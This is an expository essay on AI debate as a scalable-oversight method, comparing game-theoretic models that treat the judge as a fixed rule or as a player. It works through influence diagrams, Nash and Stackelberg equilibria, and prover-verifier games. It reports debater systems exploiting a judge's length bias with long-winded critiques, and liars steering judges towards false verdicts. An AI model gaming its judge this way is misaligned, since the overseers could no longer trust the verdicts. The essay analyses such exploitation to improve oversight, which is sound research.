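# The Judge in AI Debate as a Fixed Rule or as a Player

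## The debate game and two ways to model its judge

AI debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions that people cannot easily answer or check. Two systems argue before a judge, who is a person in the original proposal and a weaker AI model in many experiments. The system that persuades the judge earns a reward, and training makes each system better at earning it. Debate is one approach to scalable oversight, the study of how to supervise AI systems whose work is too hard for a human to evaluate unaided.

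To prove anything about debate, a theorist has to model it as a game and specify the players. The two debaters are obviously players, but the judge's role is less clear. One model treats the judge as a fixed rule that gives each possible verdict a known probability based on the transcript. The other treats the judge as a third player, with a goal and some choice about how to pursue it. The two models can give different predictions about the same pair of debaters.

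### How a debate runs

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, set out the game in five steps:

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a set limit.
4. The judge reads the whole exchange and decides which debater won.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss (the game is "zero-sum"), so each tries to make its own victory as likely as possible.

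In the running example, two debaters answer a question about where to go on vacation. Alice goes first and says Alaska, and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice then points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. They continue until they reach a statement that the judge can assess correctly and neither side can overturn. The debate follows a single path through an enormous tree of possible arguments, and the hope is that strong opponents will pick the path that matters. If Alice switches to Hawaii halfway through, she should lose, because Bali was evidently enough to beat Alaska. After training, the debate is no longer necessary, so a user just asks the question and takes the answer from step 2.

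All of this depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." They say that whether this holds in a given setting is an empirical question. If it does, they also hope that at equilibrium both debaters tell the truth as convincingly as they can, that ordinary training methods can find such an equilibrium, and that the resulting systems are about as capable as systems trained with no safety measures.

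A theorem supports this optimism, though Irving and colleagues offer it as an analogy. In the theorem, the human judge is replaced by a simple algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows only moderately with the length of the input. If one system proposes an answer x and H checks it, they can settle questions of the form "is there an x that H accepts?", the class known as NP. If an opponent then replies with y, the question becomes "is there an x that H accepts whatever y the opponent picks?", which covers harder problems. With enough rounds, optimal play settles every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. H stays the same whatever the debaters do.

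Recent evidence on the central claim is mixed, and much seems to depend on who judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) measured how often debate moved judges who started out wrong towards the right answer, and how often it misled those who started out right. Debate helped human judges correct themselves, but not weaker AI models. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker AI models judge stronger ones on programming and logic puzzles, where a computer could check the verdicts. A critic's arguments made the judge's verdicts more accurate in three of five pairings of models and had no effect in the other two. In those two, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objections instead of checking them.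 Five pairings are few, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, but the pattern suggests that adding a critic is not enough to make lies easy to refute, and that the judge also has to check the critic's objections.

### Training one system on approval

The main alternative to debate is reward modelling, which has no opponent. As Leike, Krueger and colleagues describe it in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a user gives feedback on what a system does, and a second model, the reward model, learns from that feedback to predict what the user would approve of. The system then trains by trial and error to score well with the reward model, while the user keeps giving new feedback.

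The approach assumes that for many tasks, evaluating a result is easier than producing it. Leike and colleagues point out that a bare yes-or-no answer can be as hard to check as to find, although asking for an explanation usually makes checking the easier task again. Versions of this method are now standard. According to Elasky and colleagues, developers training models on work that no program can check, such as creative writing, typically base the reward on ratings from humans or another AI model.

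Debate can also use a reward model. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues suggest training a model to predict the judge's verdicts and letting it decide most debates. Debate therefore differs from reward modelling in having an opponent, not in whether a person or a model gives the reward.

### Chance, decision and utility

Influence diagrams, which are graphs with three kinds of node, are a convenient way to compare such set-ups. A chance node is a variable for which the modeller fixes in advance the probability of each value, given the node's inputs. A decision node is a variable whose value a player chooses. A utility node holds a player's payoff. Arrows into chance and utility nodes show what those nodes depend on, and arrows into a decision node show what the player can see when choosing. Daphne Koller and Brian Milch extended the diagrams to several players in 2003.

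*Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) illustrates them with a job market. A chance node determines whether a worker is hard-working or lazy. The worker knows their own temperament and decides whether to go to university. A firm's automated hiring system, whose only input is whether the worker went to university, then decides whether to offer a job. A job adds 5 to the worker's payoff, and university subtracts 1 if the worker is hard-working or 2 if lazy. The firm gains 3 from hiring a hard worker, loses 2 from hiring a lazy one, and loses 1 if it turns a hard worker away.

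A policy gives the probability of each choice for each thing the player may observe. For example, a policy could be "offer a job to every graduate and to nobody else". A policy is a best response if no other policy would give the player a higher expected payoff, with the other players' policies held fixed. Against the graduates-only hiring policy, the worker's best response is to go to university whatever their temperament, since a payoff of 4 or 3 is higher than 0.

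A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies in which every player's policy is a best response to the others. Whether the hiring rule and the worker's reply form one depends on how many workers are hard-working. Everyone now has a degree, so the firm can't use degrees to identify hard-working applicants. If half of all workers are hard-working, hiring every graduate earns the firm an average of 0.5 per applicant, while hiring no one loses 0.5, so the two policies are in equilibrium. If only a quarter are hard-working, hiring every graduate loses 0.75 per applicant, while hiring no one loses 0.25. The firm would then do better by changing its rule, so the two policies are not in equilibrium.

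Now suppose the modeller had written the same hiring rule into the diagram as a chance node. The worker still goes to university, but whether the firm would prefer a different rule has no bearing on the result, because the firm is no longer choosing anything. More generally, Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2021) state in *Equilibrium Refinements for Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams* that fixing a player's policy turns the player's decision nodes into chance nodes with that policy as their probabilities. A chance node and a decision node can thus describe the same behaviour, but the behaviour has to be in the player's interest only if it is modelled as a decision.

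The conversion also works in the other direction. *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* (2025) includes a problem about deterring an adversary. Turning the adversary's choice between aggression and restraint into a decision node makes this problem a two-player game. The adversary then also needs a utility node, because a player needs an objective to guide its choices.

### Three proposals as diagrams

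Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, drew the leading proposals for safe AI in this notation. Their diagram of debate begins with the user's question, Q, followed by the two systems' statements. Each statement is a decision node belonging to the system that makes it. The statements feed into the user's judgment, J, which determines a reward for each system. J is a chance node that belongs to neither system, and the user has no decision or utility nodes.

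Everitt and colleagues represented the user's feedback in reward modelling as the output of a "data-generation process", G. The inputs to G are what the system has done so far and the user's preferences, which the system cannot observe. The reward at each step is whatever the reward model predicts from the feedback collected up to then. Here too the user makes no choices, because G mechanically turns behaviour and preferences into data.

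The human is a player in their diagram of a third proposal, cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defines it as a game between a human and a robot who receive the same reward. Only the human knows what earns the reward, and the robot has to infer this from the human's actions. In the diagram, those actions are decision nodes, and the reward depends directly on the human's true preferences. In reward modelling, those preferences affect the reward only through the feedback data, so an error in the feedback becomes an error in the reward.

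Making the human a player changes what the human does, as an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues shows. A person makes two office supplies, and then a robot makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose the person values a staple at 0.51 and a paperclip at 0.49. Someone who ignored the robot would make two staples, worth 1.02, since one of each is worth only 1.00. But a robot that expects people to behave this way, and has no prior idea of their tastes, would take the two staples as a sign of a fairly strong preference and make 90 more, worth 45.9. If the person instead makes one of each, and the robot takes that as near-indifference, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. The person loses 0.02 on the first two items but gains 4.1 on the robot's. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast their approach with an earlier model that treated the human as part of the environment, and argue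 that treating the human as an actor is crucial to capturing this incentive to teach the robot.

The three diagrams therefore differ both in the rules of the proposals and in how they model the human. Debate and reward modelling are similar in the second respect, since the human has no goal in either. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the human actively tries to communicate, and some of the proposal's apparent advantage may come from that assumption rather than from the protocol. The rules of debate would also allow a modeller to give J a payoff and make it a decision.

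Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the modeller has some choice about which parts of a proposal to treat as agents. Their diagrams rely on what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance, which means treating something as an agent with a goal whenever doing so predicts its behaviour well. For example, in one version of reward modelling, AI systems from earlier rounds of training help the user to evaluate later ones. These helpers could have been players with their own decision nodes, but Everitt and colleagues found that this complicated the diagram without adding much insight, so they included the helpers in G. That is reasonable for an overview diagram, but it is less obviously safe to treat a judge the same way when its verdict is the only source of reward.

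### The case for a fixed judge

In *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, Kovařík and Carey (2019) gave debate its first detailed game-theoretic treatment. In a footnote, they say they find it more useful to view the judge as a parameter of the game than as a player in it. The judge then determines which answers are legal, which arguments the debaters may make, when the debate ends, what evidence gets checked, and what the payoffs are, so changing the judge changes the game. Similarly, they would model a judge who interrupts with questions as a "chance" player with a fixed strategy.

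Kovařík and Carey have a good mathematical reason to treat the judge as a parameter. It makes debate a zero-sum game between two players, and in such a game every Nash equilibrium gives a player the same expected payoff. They can therefore assign a single value to the argument that would follow any pair of answers. This reduces the choice of answers to a simple table of payoffs, and they can ask whether the answers that do best in it are true. A judge with separate goals would be a third player, and three-player games are not guaranteed to have a single value. Games with more than two players are also harder to solve, as Irving and colleagues note when they consider adding more debaters.

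Irving and colleagues kept the judge fixed during the debates in their own experiment. They argue that training it alongside the debaters would have been a particularly bad test, because it would have required the right answers at the time of the debate. Debate is meant for questions where nobody has those answers. Their judge was an image classifier trained beforehand to recognise handwritten digits from six randomly chosen pixels. Alone, it was right 59.4% of the time. In the debates, two debaters who could see the whole image took turns revealing pixels to the judge. One argued for the true digit and the other for a false one. The honest debater won on 88.9% of the images when the liar had to name the false digit in advance, and on 74.4% when the liar could leave it open.

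Theorists have mostly taken this approach. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), earlier theoretical work designs rules that constrain the debaters and specify how the human judge should evaluate their arguments. In *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out that previous analyses mostly assume that the debaters already know the judge. In their own model, the debaters must discover the judge's rule one verdict at a time, but the judge still follows a rule that does not respond to them.

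They also take up the common complaint that debate assumes humans never err. For any constant d greater than 1, they show that there are problems debaters can learn with at most d mistakes if every verdict follows the rule. If k verdicts are corrupted, the number of mistakes grows at least in proportion to d times k. Each bad verdict can therefore cause several wrong answers, whereas in ordinary online learning each corrupted label adds close to one mistake in the long run.

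Those errors fall on arbitrary rounds, but debaters in training have a reason to look for errors. In preliminary experiments for *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), with no constraints on the critic's turn, the critic soon dominated the game by producing long-winded critiques, because the judge favored length. The researchers concluded that exploiting the judge is the default outcome of debate training with current models unless the rules restrict the players. A fixed judge can be exploited the same way every time, whereas a person who cared about getting the answer right might eventually notice that the longer speech kept winning and start to discount length. What is lost by modelling the judge as a fixed rule if the real judge has goals and adapts?

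## How the equilibria change when the judge becomes a player

Making the judge a player with goals can change the equilibria even if the judge gives the same verdicts as a fixed judge in every debate that actually happens, because debaters also care about how the judge would rule if they argued differently. The modeller specifies those rulings for a fixed judge, but a judge who is a player chooses them, and may have no particular reason to choose well, since the verdict in a debate that never happens affects nobody's payoff.

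### Fixing the judge's policy

We can compare the two models using a diagram in which the verdict is a decision node. Fixing the judge's policy turns that node into a chance node and leaves the arrows unchanged. Koller and Milch described this operation in *Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams for Representing and Solving Games* (2001), the conference version of their 2003 article. It works because a policy, like a chance node's probability table, gives the probability of each value for each combination of inputs. Fixing every player's policy leaves an ordinary probability model, from which we can calculate each player's expected utility.

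Fixing a policy therefore changes no payoffs, and this is enough to show how the equilibria of the two models are related. Call the debaters A and B and the judge J, with policies a, b and j. The three policies are a Nash equilibrium of the three-player game if they meet three conditions:

1. A cannot gain by switching: u_A(a, b, j) ≥ u_A(a′, b, j) for every other policy a′.
2. B cannot gain by switching: u_B(a, b, j) ≥ u_B(a, b′, j) for every b′.
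3. J cannot gain by switching: u_J(a, b, j) ≥ u_J(a, b, j′) for every j′.

When j is fixed, the judge has nothing to choose, so condition 3 no longer applies. Conditions 1 and 2 are unchanged, and together they mean that (a, b) is an equilibrium between the debaters, given that judge. So (a, b, j) is an equilibrium of the three-player game if and only if (a, b) is an equilibrium with j fixed and j is a best response to a and b.

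For any particular judge policy, giving the judge a goal can only remove equilibria. But the three-player game can still have more equilibria overall than a game with a fixed judge, because it allows every policy the judge might have, and each equilibrium can involve a different one.

Condition 3 also limits how badly a judge can do. A judge can always ignore the transcript, and its accuracy when it does so doesn't depend on the debaters. A judge who wants to be accurate is therefore at least as accurate in equilibrium as it would be without a debate. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) uses this "ignore" strategy to prove that competitive debate need not raise the judge's error rate above what the initial information allows. A fixed judge has no such guarantee. If liars can persuade it 60% of the time, it will be wrong 60% of the time, which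 is worse than flipping a coin.

### From one value to several

With the judge fixed, debate is a two-player zero-sum game, so all its equilibria have the same value. Its equilibrium policies are also interchangeable: if (a, b) and (a′, b′) are equilibria, then so is (a, b′). A debater therefore doesn't have to guess which equilibrium the opponent is playing. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (2025) uses the single value to score rules for picking winners. In each situation, a rule defines a zero-sum game between the debaters, and the values of these games determine how much the person using the rule loses by failing to favour the right debater.

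Equilibria with the same value can still differ in accuracy. They are all equally accurate if the rules assign one debater the true answer and the other a false one, because the honest debater's chance of winning is then the judge's accuracy. But when debaters choose their own answers, each can expect the same payoff whether those answers are good or bad. Kovařík and Carey show this in a toy model called feature debate, in which the answer is a number, each argument reveals one fact about the world, and the judge updates correctly. The optimal answers are all those between the belief the judge would reach if the debater pushing for a low number had the last word and the belief it would reach if the debater pushing for a high number did. Some of these answers may be closer to the truth than others.

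For this reason, Kovařík and Carey call a debate truth-promoting only if it gives true answers in every equilibrium. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) sets a similar standard, under which a protocol succeeds if, in every equilibrium, the answering system is right on almost all questions.

That standard is harder to meet when the judge is a player with its own goal, because the equilibria no longer have to share a value. Hammond and colleagues prove that at least one equilibrium exists whenever no player forgets what it has seen and done. But there may be several, and the definition of a Nash equilibrium doesn't determine which one to expect.

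*Truthful AI Advisors* (2026) tests the honesty of language models with a standard example from the economics of communication, a model by Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel. An adviser knows a number that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The adviser sends a message to a receiver, who then picks a number. The receiver wants to match the true number, while the adviser wants the receiver to pick something slightly higher, say by 0.1.

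In one equilibrium, known as babbling, the messages mean nothing and the receiver always picks 0.5. Neither side can improve on this alone, because the receiver learns nothing by listening and the adviser can't influence a receiver who ignores the messages. In another equilibrium, the adviser reveals whether the number is above or below 0.3, and the receiver picks the middle of that range. The receiver's average squared error is about 0.083 in the first case and 0.031 in the second. *Truthful AI Advisors* takes the most informative equilibrium as its benchmark, which makes sense for testing whether a model reveals more than self-interest would predict. That is still the analyst's choice, and a real adviser and receiver might be babbling.

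*Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (2026) models a judge listening to two competing speakers, an expert and a quack, and finds that the judge does best in an equilibrium where the expert reports the truth. Once the expert's strategy is fixed, the remaining game is zero-sum, the same simpler structure that debate theorists get by fixing the judge.

### An example with speeches and checks

A small example shows how much can depend on whether the judge is modeled as a fixed rule or as a player. One debater defends the true answer and the other a false one. The judge gives each a prior probability of 1/2 of being right and treats them alike apart from what they say. Each debater can either speak at length or offer a short check, meaning one specific claim the judge can try to verify.

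An honest check always holds up. The judge catches a false check with probability 0.6, and the debater who offered it then loses. If both debaters offer checks and the judge catches neither, the judge tosses a coin, so the honest debater wins with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8. If both speak at length, the judge finds the truth with probability 0.6.

In the remaining case, one debater gives a speech and the other offers a check that the judge hasn't caught. Suppose the judge is biased towards length and picks the speech with probability 0.8. The table gives the honest debater's chance of winning under this judge and two others, one who picks the speech with probability 0.3 and one who never picks it.

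| Honest debater | Liar | Picks speech: 0.8 | Picks speech: 0.3 | Picks speech: 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Speech | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Speech | Check | 0.92 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Check | Speech | 0.20 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Check | Check | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

When the biased judge is a fixed rule, the liar should speak at length whatever the honest debater does. This lowers the honest debater's chance of winning from 0.92 to 0.60 if the honest debater also speaks at length, and from 0.80 to 0.20 if the honest debater offers a check. The honest debater therefore does better by speaking at length too. Two long speeches are the only equilibrium, and the judge's accuracy is 0.6.

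If the judge now receives a payoff of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one, the speech equilibrium survives. When both debaters speak at length, the judge never has to choose between a speech and a check, so its bias never affects a verdict. Replacing 0.8 with any other number would leave the judge's accuracy at 0.6, which makes the biased policy a best response. That bias still keeps the honest debater from offering a check.

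There is also a second equilibrium. Suppose both debaters offer checks and the judge always sides with an uncaught check over a speech. The honest debater wins with probability 0.8, which would fall to 0.6 if it switched to a speech. The liar wins with probability 0.2 and would always lose if it switched to a speech. The judge already uses all the available evidence, so no player can gain by changing policy alone. Accuracy is 0.8.

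Condition 3 removes the equilibrium in which the judge picks the speech with probability 0.3. When this policy is a fixed rule, the liar speaks, the honest debater offers a check, and accuracy is 0.7. Since only the honest debater offers a check, a judge who cared about accuracy could be right every time by always siding with the check. The policy is therefore not a best response, so the equilibrium disappears when the judge becomes a player. If the judge did switch, the liar would start offering checks too.

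More generally, the speech equilibrium exists for any judge who picks the speech over an uncaught check at least 40% of the time, and the check equilibrium exists for any judge who does so at most 20% of the time. The three-player game has no other equilibrium outcomes, even if the debaters randomise, as long as the judge rejects false checks it has caught and follows any evidence the speeches give.

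The judge and the honest debater would both prefer the check equilibrium, but neither can reach it alone. If only the judge changes policy, the debaters go on making speeches and accuracy stays at 0.6. If only the honest debater changes, the biased judge picks the liar 80% of the time. With a fixed judge, by contrast, the debaters could each play a policy from a different equilibrium without harm. The judge would do better if it could commit to the new policy before the debaters choose theirs.

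This also makes it less likely that a well-meaning judge would notice its bias and correct it. The judge may notice that it favors length while some debaters speak briefly and keep losing. Once everyone speaks at length, winners and losers no longer differ in this way, so nothing in the judge's experience would reveal the bias.

### When someone changes the debaters

The two models can also lead to opposite advice for training debaters. Hammond and colleagues distinguish changes that the other players know about when choosing their policies from changes that come too late for them to respond. They illustrate this with the hiring example, assuming half of workers are hard-working.

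Suppose a lottery sends half of all workers to university, regardless of temperament. A firm that knows about the lottery can learn nothing about an applicant from a degree, so its best policy is to hire everyone, and the average worker gets 4.25. If the firm instead keeps its rule of hiring only graduates, half of workers get no job and the average falls to 1.75.

Something similar happens if a developer trains the honest debater to always offer checks. With the biased judge fixed, the liar replies with long speeches and accuracy falls from 0.6 to 0.2. If the judge knows about the training and wants to be accurate, the only equilibrium is for both debaters to offer checks, and accuracy rises to 0.8. Whether the training is a good idea therefore depends on whether the judge will respond to it, and a diagram with a fixed judge assumes that it won't.

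### Empty threats and strategic reliance

One way game theorists rule out implausible equilibria is subgame perfection, due to Reinhard Selten. A subgame is a part of a game that one can solve separately from the rest, and a subgame perfect equilibrium is a set of policies that forms a Nash equilibrium in every subgame, including those the players never reach.

The deterrence problem in *Graphical Models for Decision-Making* has a Nash equilibrium that subgame perfection rules out. A defender chooses whether to be ready to retaliate or to bluff, and an adversary sees the choice before deciding whether to attack. If the adversary attacks a defender who will retaliate, each side loses 1,000. If it leaves that defender alone, it loses only 1. It gains 1 by attacking a bluffer. The adversary might threaten to attack in either case. If the defender believes the threat, bluffing is the better option,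 and the two policies are a Nash equilibrium. But the threat is not credible, because the adversary would never want to attack a defender who will retaliate. In the only subgame perfect equilibrium, the defender is ready to retaliate and the adversary would attack only a bluffer.

The judge's bias towards speeches also looks like an empty threat, because it deters the honest debater from offering a check and the judge never has to act on it. But ruling it out the same way would require showing that picking the speech over an uncaught check is a mistake, and that depends on who offers checks. The judge should side with the check if checks come mostly from honest debaters, and with the speech if they come mostly from liars.

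Koller and Milch call this kind of dependence strategic reliance. One decision relies on another if changing the policy for the second can make an optimal policy for the first stop being optimal. In their main example, a homeowner considers poisoning a neighbour's tree to get a view of the ocean. The neighbour can't see the poisoning but can see whether the tree is sick, and may call a tree doctor. The homeowner's decision relies on the neighbour's policy, because poisoning the tree is less useful if the neighbour would call the doctor. The neighbour's decision doesn't rely on the homeowner's, because whether to call the doctor depends on the state of the tree, not on what caused it.

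A player who sees another player's move may still need to know that player's policy to respond well. Koller and Milch describe a card game in which one player looks at a card and decides whether to bet, and the other sees the bet but not the card. The second player's best guess about the card depends on which cards the first player would bet on. Similarly, a judge sees the debaters' arguments, but what the judge can infer about the truth from them depends on when honest and dishonest debaters would make them.

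One can test for reliance using only the diagram. To find out whether decision D relies on decision D′:

1. Add a new parent to D′, representing the policy used there.
2. Treat D, and everything the player can see when choosing D, as known.
3. Look for an open path from the new parent to a payoff that belongs to the player at D and that D can affect. If there is one, D relies on D′.

Formally, D relies on D′ if the new parent is not d-separated from that payoff. Two nodes are d-separated if every path between them is closed. A known node closes a path that runs straight through it, or that leaves it in both directions. But if two arrows on the path point into the same node, the path is open only if that node, or something downstream of it, is known. In the hiring example, temperament and the worker's policy both affect whether the worker has a degree, so seeing the degree opens a path between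 them. Someone who sees the degree and learns that lazy workers rarely study has evidence that this worker is hard-working.

We can apply this to a judge whose payoff is accuracy. Let T be the fact of which debater is right. T affects what each debater says, and T and the verdict together determine the judge's payoff. If we add a policy node pointing to one debater's statement, a path runs from the policy to the statement, back up to T, and down to the judge's payoff. The arrows from the policy and T both point into the statement, which the judge has read, so the path is open and the judge relies on that debater's policy. The same is true for the other debater. The debaters also rely on the judge's policy, because their rewards depend on a verdict that they can't see when they speak.

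The decisions therefore all depend on each other, and nobody can solve any part of the game separately. The only subgame is the whole game, so every Nash equilibrium is subgame perfect. Requiring subgame perfection therefore doesn't narrow down which speeches and checks can occur in equilibrium.

The test uses only the diagram, not the probabilities and payoffs. Koller and Milch prove that if the test finds no open path, there is no reliance. If it finds one, some probabilities and payoffs produce reliance, but others may not. For example, if the judge caught every false check, the author of an uncaught check would have to be honest. The judge could then interpret the check without knowing anything about the debaters' policies, even though the diagram would have the same arrows.

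The hiring game contains the same loop, since the worker's choice relies on the firm's policy and the firm's on the worker's. When half of workers are hard-working, Hammond and colleagues find three families of equilibria:

- Nobody goes to university, and the firm hires everyone without a degree. The worker's average payoff is 5.
- Half of the hard workers and none of the lazy ones go. The firm hires all graduates and four-fifths of the others. The worker gets 4.
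- Everyone goes. The firm hires all graduates and would hire at most three-fifths of any others. The worker gets 3.5.

The firm's average payoff is 0.5 in all three equilibria, so the firm has no reason to prefer the one in which nobody wastes effort on a degree.

### Allowing for slips

Selten's other refinement, trembling-hand perfection, doesn't need subgames. It supposes that players occasionally make mistakes, so every choice has at least a small probability. An equilibrium passes if it is the limit of equilibria in games with mistakes, as the probability of a mistake goes to zero. The judge then has to choose a sensible verdict for every possible debate, because each one will sometimes happen.

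Suppose both debaters normally speak at length, but the honest debater slips and offers a check with small probability *e*, and the liar with small probability *f*. All of the honest debater's checks hold up, compared with only 40% of the liar's. When the judge sees an uncaught check against a speech, the probability that the check is honest is therefore about

*e* / (*e* + 0.4*f*).

If the two debaters slip equally often, this is 1/1.4, or about 0.71, so the judge should side with the check. The honest debater will then want to offer checks on purpose, and the speech equilibrium no longer holds.

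The judge has reason to favour the speech only if 0.4*f* is greater than *e*, that is, if the liar slips more than 2.5 times as often as the honest debater. In that case the judge should pick the speech every time, rather than 80% of the time, but both debaters still speak and accuracy is still 0.6. The original 80% policy remains optimal only if the ratio is exactly 2.5, where the judge has no preference. The check equilibrium holds when slips are equally common, but fails if the honest debater slips into speeches more than 2.5 times as often as the liar.

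Trembling-hand perfection rules out neither equilibrium, because an equilibrium only needs to survive some pattern of slips, and both do. Eliminating the speech equilibrium also requires assuming that the honest debater and the liar slip about equally often. That seems a natural starting point when the same model plays both roles in training, but it may not hold. If the judge always favours speeches, slipping into a check lowers the honest debater's chance of winning by 0.6 but the liar's by only 0.4, so training might eliminate the honest debater's slips sooner.

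Better checking makes the result less sensitive to such assumptions. If the judge catches false checks with probability *c*, the liar has to slip more than 1/(1 − *c*) times as often for the speech outcome to survive. When *c* is 0.9, that means more than ten times as often.

The equilibrium in which every worker goes to university is fragile for similar reasons. It depends on how the firm would treat applicants without degrees, but in this equilibrium there are none. If hard-working and lazy workers skip university by accident equally often, half of the applicants without degrees are hard-working. The firm should then hire applicants without degrees, so workers have no reason to go to university. The equilibrium holds only if lazy workers skip university by accident at least twice as often as hard-working ones do, which is plausible because university takes them more effort.

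### A judge who only applies rules

A judge with a payoff doesn't always have to consider the debaters' policies. Suppose the judge earns a payoff for applying a rulebook correctly to the transcript, whether or not the resulting verdict is true. The judge is still a player, but the diagram no longer has an arrow from T to the judge's payoff. T can affect that payoff only through things the judge has already seen, such as the debaters' statements and the results of any checks. Observing these nodes blocks every path from a debater's policy to the judge's payoff, so the judge doesn't rely on the debaters.

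This breaks the loop because the judge can work out the best verdict for each transcript without asking why the debaters wrote it, though the debaters still need to know how the judge will decide. Plain Nash equilibrium would still let the judge threaten to break the rules on transcripts that never occur. Subgame perfection now excludes such threats because it requires the judge to follow the rulebook on every transcript.

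Hammond and colleagues describe a version of the hiring game that works the same way. The firm has a new vacancy and cares only whether the applicant studied, not about their temperament. A tree of the possible moves still has no smaller subgames, because the firm can't see the applicant's temperament. The influence diagram shows that temperament no longer matters to the firm, so one can solve parts of the game separately. The firm can decide what to do with graduates and non-graduates without knowing what kinds of people go to university.

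In the speech-or-check example, the rulebook would settle which equilibrium occurs. If an uncaught check beats a speech under the rules, both debaters offer checks and accuracy is 0.8. If the speech wins, both speak and accuracy is 0.6. The way to get a better outcome is then to write better rules. Some protocols aim to make the debaters' task just as simple. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, following the protocol honestly and correctly is a dominant strategy for each debater, a best response to anything the opponent might do. A debater therefore doesn't need to predict which equilibrium the opponent expects.

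With a judge like this, a theorist can replace the decision node with a chance node that follows the rulebook, and the analysis changes only when there are ties. If the rules allow either verdict on some transcript, the judge has more than one best policy, and the debaters may argue differently depending on which one they expect. The theorist has to choose one way of breaking the tie when specifying the chance node, although a judge who is a player could break it in any way the rules permit.

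## What changes when the judge commits first

A judge could secure the better equilibrium in the speech-or-check example by irrevocably announcing, before the debaters choose their policies, that an uncaught check beats a speech.

### Leaders and followers

In game theory, a leader is a player who commits to a policy first, in full view of the others, and the players who respond are followers. In a Stackelberg equilibrium, the leader chooses the policy that gives it the highest payoff, given that the followers will play best responses. A judge who leads therefore compares rules by how well each would do after the debaters had adapted to it, whereas a judge in a Nash equilibrium takes the debaters' policies as given.

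If the followers have several equally good replies, the leader's payoff may depend on which they pick. *Neural Interactive Proofs* (Hammond and Adam-Day, 2024) assumes they pick the one that is worst for the leader. This assumption matters little in a debate where the rules assign one side the truth, because all the debaters' equilibria under a given rule are then equally accurate. The best committed judge is therefore at least as accurate as the judge in any Nash equilibrium, since it could announce that judge's rule.

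Whether a judge has committed or is simply fixed, debaters face a rule that won't change, which a theorist can draw as a chance node. But a committed judge has compared the available rules and picked the best, while a fixed judge may follow any rule, including a poor one that nobody selected, such as the habits of whatever language model an experimenter had available. Finding the best rule can be hard. In the model of *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, even deciding whether a perfect rule exists is NP-complete, so no known method solves every large case quickly.

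A judge can also choose its rule last, after learning the debaters' policies. Such a judge can always choose the best reply to those policies, but the debaters can foresee that reply and plan around it.

The leader can also be a debater. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, Alice leads and her opponent Bob follows. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* criticises this arrangement because Bob's winning reply may depend on Alice's policy in complicated ways, which makes training less stable than when honesty is each debater's best policy whatever the other does.

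### The prover-verifier game

Anil, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games*, worked out how the order of choice matters in a simpler game with a single debater, the prover, and a judge, the verifier. The question has a yes-or-no answer. The prover sends one message, and the judge, who is too weak to answer reliably alone, reads it and gives a probability to each answer. The two players try to minimise different losses:

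- The judge's loss is the average of −log(probability given to the correct answer).
- The prover's loss is the average of −log(probability given to "yes").

The prover therefore argues for "yes" whether or not that is correct. The two players want different verdicts only when the correct answer is no.

Anil and colleagues look for a judge with two properties from the theory of interactive proofs. The judge is complete if some prover can convince it of "yes" whenever "yes" is correct. It is sound if no prover can convince it of "yes" when the correct answer is "no". They assume that at least one policy available to the judge has both properties, and ask whether equilibrium play will lead to such a policy.

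The answer depends on who chooses a policy first and on when the players learn which problem they face. In the table, "necessary" means that every sound and complete protocol is an equilibrium, and "sufficient" means that every equilibrium is a sound and complete protocol.

| Order of events | Necessary | Sufficient | What goes wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge, prover, problem | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
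| Judge, problem, prover | Yes | Yes | Nothing |
| Both together, then problem | Yes | No | Judge may ignore the prover |
| Prover, judge, problem | No | No | Prover sends noise |
| Prover, problem, judge | No | No | Judge needs no proof |
| Problem, then both together | No | No | Judge needs no proof |
| Problem, judge, prover | No | No | Judge needs no proof |
| Problem, prover, judge | No | No | Judge needs no proof |

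In the last four rows, the judge already knows the problem when it chooses its policy. It can adopt "always answer yes" or "always answer no", whichever is right, without checking anything. Anil and colleagues call this the trivial verifier.

The judge commits only in the first two rows. Suppose it announces a sound and complete policy. The prover can win every case where "yes" is true and none where it is false, so it has nothing to gain by changing its messages. The judge makes no errors, so it has nothing to gain by changing its policy either, and the protocol is an equilibrium. Conversely, any unsound or incomplete policy will fail on some problem once the prover has responded to it. A judge who leads would not choose such a policy, because announcing a sound and complete one would reduce its loss to zero.

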